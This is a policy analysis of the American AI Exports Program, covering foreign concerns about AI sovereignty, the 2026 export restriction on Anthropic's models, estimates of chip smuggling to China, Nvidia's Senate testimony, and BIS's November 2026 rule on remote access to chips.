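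Security here mainly means keeping a government's data private, including from the American company that stores it. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage or moving over a network, but a computer usually has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect the data during that step too. With it, a health ministry could run an AI model on patient records in an American-operated data center without letting the operator read them. At least two American cloud companies already offer this in countries such as Brazil, India and South Africa. It costs more than ordinary cloud computing, so Scanlon and Chilukuri want the program to cover part of the difference for sensitive work.

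Resilience means keeping services running in a crisis, and Scanlon and Chilukuri cite it to argue against keeping all data inside a country's borders. Iranian strikes on the United Arab Emirates disabled two of Amazon's three data centers in the region, and local data rules limited the use of backups abroad. Openness means offering open-weight models, which a government can adapt and run on its own machines. American companies would earn less from these models and have less control over misuse, but if they offer none, buyers may choose cheaper Chinese ones.

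Partnership means giving local companies a real role. In Honduras, the Californian company MeetKai set up a national AI platform through Hondutel, the state telephone company. Hondutel gave MeetKai official standing and access to government that it would have struggled to get alone. The platform launched only in November 2025, so it is better evidence that a local partner can help a foreign company gain access than that the service is useful. Scanlon and Chilukuri want proposals with credible local partners to have a better chance of federal financing.

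The Center for Data Innovation is much less sympathetic to AI sovereignty, which it considers protectionist in almost every case. It would let countries set their own AI rules but admit them to the program only if they agreed not to shut out American companies or favor domestic ones. That condition would be hard to combine with CNAS's proposals, since many governments want sovereignty partly to build up their own companies.

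A better reply to the sovereignty objection is that almost no country can be fully independent in AI. IFP cites estimates that China made at most 805,000 AI chips in 2025, while American companies sold perhaps 11 million. A government that refuses American hardware therefore has few other places to get AI chips in quantity. Most countries can only choose which kinds of dependence to accept, and they may accept a data center on their own soil with a local partner. Some will still refuse American suppliers. France hosted its national health data on Microsoft's cloud, but moved the data to a French supplier after years of controversy over possible American access.

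The Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a think tank in Berlin, offers two readings of the program in *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026). In one, the administration has no coherent plan and is leaving the strategy to industry. In the other, the program is an aggressive tool of trade policy, and Washington could make access to the best American chips or models conditional on buying the rest of the American stack. GPPi expects the truth to be a mixture. It advises European governments to decide which layers to build themselves and where to accept dependence. It also sees an opening for European suppliers such as Nokia, Siemens and SAP, which showed interest in joining American packages.

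### The restriction on Anthropic's newest models

In June 2026, while companies were still preparing their applications, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered everyone who was not a "U.S. person", including people inside the United States, so in effect Anthropic had to switch the models off worldwide. The government restored access 18 days later, according to *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026).

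The government cited a cybersecurity risk. The White House defended the decision as a balance between innovation and national security, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*. Ball told Axios that the government's willingness to cut off foreign access to the best American models so abruptly showed that the export strategy was "no longer relevant to decision makers in the U.S. government". A lobbyist told Axios that the episode could be a one-off, but that companies would need a backup in case they lost a layer of their stack.

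Brad Smith of Microsoft said the government was right to act on an urgent risk, but that export controls were the only regulatory tool it had (Nolan 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*). In his account, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from the market, and when Anthropic refused, they used export controls to take it away from everyone. He therefore thought foreigners were wrong to see themselves as the target. But he concluded that people would not buy American AI without "certainty of supply".

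Smith may be right about the motive, but a foreign hospital loses its AI model either way. Politicians in Europe and Canada treated the shutdown as a lesson about relying on American suppliers. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, who was acting secretary of commerce in 2013, compared it to Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance that year. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) recalls that President Obama reassured Americans that the surveillance did not apply to them, and that this reassurance alarmed everyone else. The government later added safeguards and published more about its methods, but European distrust lasted. Kerry wants Congress to create a proper system for reviewing advanced models so that allies are not taken by surprise again.

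The shutdown also shows that the usual answers to concerns about sovereignty are incomplete. Confidential computing stops an American company from reading a customer's data, but the company can still end the service. Backups in other countries don't help if Washington's order applies everywhere. IFP counts the ability to revoke access as a security advantage of American-operated cloud services, but that ability is what worried foreign governments in June. Of CNAS's four commitments, openness gives the most protection, because a government that has downloaded a model can keep running it on its own computers. The government would have to accept a less capable model, since Scanlon and Chilukuri would keep the most advanced ones closed.

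Companies still submitted 78 applications to Commerce by the end of that month, although former officials had expected far more, according to a Politico report that GPPi cites. The applicants were sellers, so their interest does not show whether buyers were deterred after seeing that Washington could cut them off.

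## Export-control advocates and the risk of chips reaching China

Most advocates of strict export controls want American AI to spread abroad, but worry that chips sold for that purpose will end up serving Chinese AI developers. They see computing power as America's main advantage because China can't make enough advanced chips for its own needs. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated that the computing power available to China was equal to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The leading chip designers had supplied the equivalent of about 20 million in total. Advocates therefore see every large data center abroad as a place where China might get some of the computing power it lacks.

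Chips could reach China through diversion, in which exported chips pass to a buyer who is not allowed to have them, or through remote access, in which a Chinese company uses chips abroad over a network. Both routes go through third countries, where the exports program is meant to increase sales. China can also buy some chips directly under American licenses. Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote an early estimate of chip smuggling for CNAS, thinks smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power (*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, 2026).

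### Estimates of diverted chips

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed public estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be roughly a third of China's total computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

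Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI lowered this number to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal, by their likely sales. Adding chips that bypass dealers brought the total to about 700,000.

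The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI allowed for known cases being anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of the total. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria had earlier reached a similar estimate of 452,000, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because Zakaria started from the CNAS estimate for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed much of its market calculation from the same work.

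Customs records provide a more independent check. Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, though two countries' trade records can also differ for innocent reasons. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) concluded from Chinese government records, trade data and corporate filings that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China in September 2026.

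### Prosecutions and Huang's testimony

The largest criminal case concerns the server maker Super Micro. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged one of its co-founders with smuggling AI servers to China. According to Epoch AI, they allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company, and explicitly allege that $510 million of them reached China in April and May 2025. A company in Bangkok reportedly received the servers. Grunewald points out that they would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred. In Singapore, prosecutors accuse the chief executive of Aperia, an early Nvidia cloud partner in the region, of running a smuggling operation. He has pleaded not guilty.

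Megaspeed, another Singapore company, shows how hard it can be to separate smuggling from legal rental. It bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Such rental was generally legal, but American officials suspect that some of the chips also went to China, which Megaspeed denies. In a late-2025 audit, Nvidia found about 86,000 of the company's chips, out of at least 136,000. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of them.

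Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described this as his first public acknowledgment of smuggling, which he had long denied. Huang said he had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspections at Megaspeed's data centers gave the impression that the company didn't want Nvidia to look at some of the boxes.

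Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). When Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of misleading the public, he replied that he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. He also blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, 2026, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*). Nvidia's chips pass through server makers, data centers and cloud companies before anyone uses them. To track them, Nvidia has introduced Fleet Intelligence, a system that helps locate chips, and created new compliance posts.

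The testimony establishes that smuggling happens, but not how much of it there is or what Nvidia knew. It also weakens any assurance that a chipmaker knows where its products are after it sells them. The senators also want to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs the exports program, and authorized a subpoena in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

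### The dispute over selling the H200 to China

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the US government received a 25 percent fee. In January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption against such licenses with case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury explains that the policy covers chips up to roughly the H200's level, so Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips do not qualify. According to another law firm, Baker McKenzie, exporters must certify that American buyers have enough supply, arrange independent testing in the United States, and show that there are checks on customers and remote use.

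CNAS objects that selling H200s to Chinese companies would undercut the exports program by easing the chip shortage that keeps China from exporting its own AI packages. If Chinese companies can buy H200s, Huawei can spare more of its chips for foreign customers, and American packages will face more competition.

Nvidia has long argued the reverse, that cutting off Chinese customers gives Huawei a protected market in which to grow. Who is right depends on what limits Chinese chip production. If factories are already making all they can, extra demand for Huawei's chips will not raise output much, and CNAS is right for now. Over several years, though, the revenue from a protected market could pay for new factories. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* objects more directly that H200 sales give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, which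 improves its chances of developing frontier models.

In November 2026, Grunewald estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China since Trump allowed their sale. An H200 does about as many calculations per second as an H100, so this is about 6 percent of Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling, and it is small compared with IFP's upper estimate of China's own chip output in 2025. China may also be limiting sales, as it restricted imports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, after Washington allowed those sales again in July 2025. A smuggled chip frees up a Huawei chip just as a licensed one does, so CNAS's argument currently applies more strongly to smuggling, where the estimated volume is larger.

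### Anthropic's position and the choice of safeguards

Anthropic supports both AI exports and strict chip controls. In April 2025, before it commented on the exports program, it supported the Diffusion Rule and asked the government to lower the number of chips that countries in the rule's middle group could import without a license and to spend more on enforcement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly opposed selling advanced chips to China.

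These views are consistent, because a company can sell access to a model abroad without giving the customer any chips. They also suit Anthropic's business. Anthropic earns money from models, so it loses little when Nvidia cannot sell chips to China, and the Chinese developers who would use those chips compete with it.

Anthropic requested rules on consortium membership, which can keep untrustworthy companies out of a package but don't control what happens in the data center afterward. IFP puts more weight on who operates the chips, because a cloud company can revoke access to its chips, while a seller has little power over chips it has sold. CNAS prefers to keep the most advanced models closed, which protects the models but doesn't protect the chips.

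Confidential computing, which CNAS supports, may make some supervision of cloud customers harder. It can hide patient records from a cloud company, but it would also hide the work of a customer secretly training a model for a Chinese developer. The company would still know who was paying and how much computing power they used, so checks on customers' identity and ownership would matter more.

IAPS argues that a full-stack package that runs only American models carries less risk of diversion than a sale of chips alone. If a data center exists to serve OpenAI's models, for example, OpenAI can see roughly how much work it is doing, and could see a shortfall if chips disappeared or went to another customer. This protection lasts only as long as the data center runs those models and someone checks, and an owner who controls the chips could later use them for something else. A package that includes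 American models but leaves spare capacity for other customers would offer much less protection.

Tracking chips would help regardless of what they run. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence suggests that some tracking is practical, despite CCIA's objections to mandatory tracking. But a voluntary system lets the seller decide how to use it.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, American controls generally let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department power over remote access (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote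 Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*).

The rule BIS released on 16 November, the day Commerce named the first 33 packages, regulates chips according to how a data center uses them, rather than regulating the rental service. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world needs a license if they know the data center will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to a subsidiary of such a company.

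The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H200s. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

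The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the necessary reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly.

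Suppose an American cloud company opens a data center in Malaysia with 10,000 H200s:

1. While the American company runs it for local customers, the chips need no license, but someone has to file the reports.
2. The company then sells the data center to a Malaysian firm. The American exemption no longer applies, so handing over the chips requires a license even though they stay in the same building.
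3. The Malaysian firm wants to rent 2,000 of the chips to a Chinese AI developer. They score nearly 32 million units together, well above the threshold, so the firm needs a license for this new use. BIS decides case by case.

The American company would have needed a license for the same Chinese customer, because its exemption covers only the country requirement. An online retailer using the chips to recommend products would not trigger the remote-access requirement, since BIS exempts commercial recommendation systems. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a license.

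### Reactions and the effect on exports

BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The tighter policy thus came from outside the department that promotes chip exports. This surprised some specialists, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

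Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data center operators to comply with US AI chip rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, so it has a strong interest in keeping its supply of American chips. BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion.

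Morrison Foerster advised companies to consider commenting before 19 January 2027 on the threshold and the treatment of linked data centers. The firm called some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable". If BIS tried to punish companies for those rentals, the companies could point to BIS's own opinions from 2009 and 2014.

The rule complicates analysts' plans to focus on swing markets. IFP and Carnegie's Lu and Winter-Levy both listed Brazil and Indonesia, where chips for locally owned data centers now need licenses. The exemption favors American cloud companies, which many control advocates consider safer operators. But it puts the local partners that CNAS wants to encourage at a disadvantage, and governments that want their own companies to run their data centers may see it as another form of dependence. The rule also makes the exports program more useful to some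 applicants, because priority in license reviews matters more where more buyers need licenses.

Washington can still approve very large sales to foreign owners. On 23 November, a week after releasing the rule, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028. Data centers run by American companies can receive up to 200,000 of them, and QAI, Qatar's national AI company, up to 100,000. The deal includes requirements on physical security, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance.

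Like the Diffusion Rule, the Qatar deal limits how many chips a country can buy, but Commerce negotiated the limit with one government instead of setting it for a whole group of countries. This lets the department match the security terms to the buyer. The deal also gives BIS another set of promises to check, and QAI's share alone is twice the number of chips that Nvidia initially could not find at Megaspeed.
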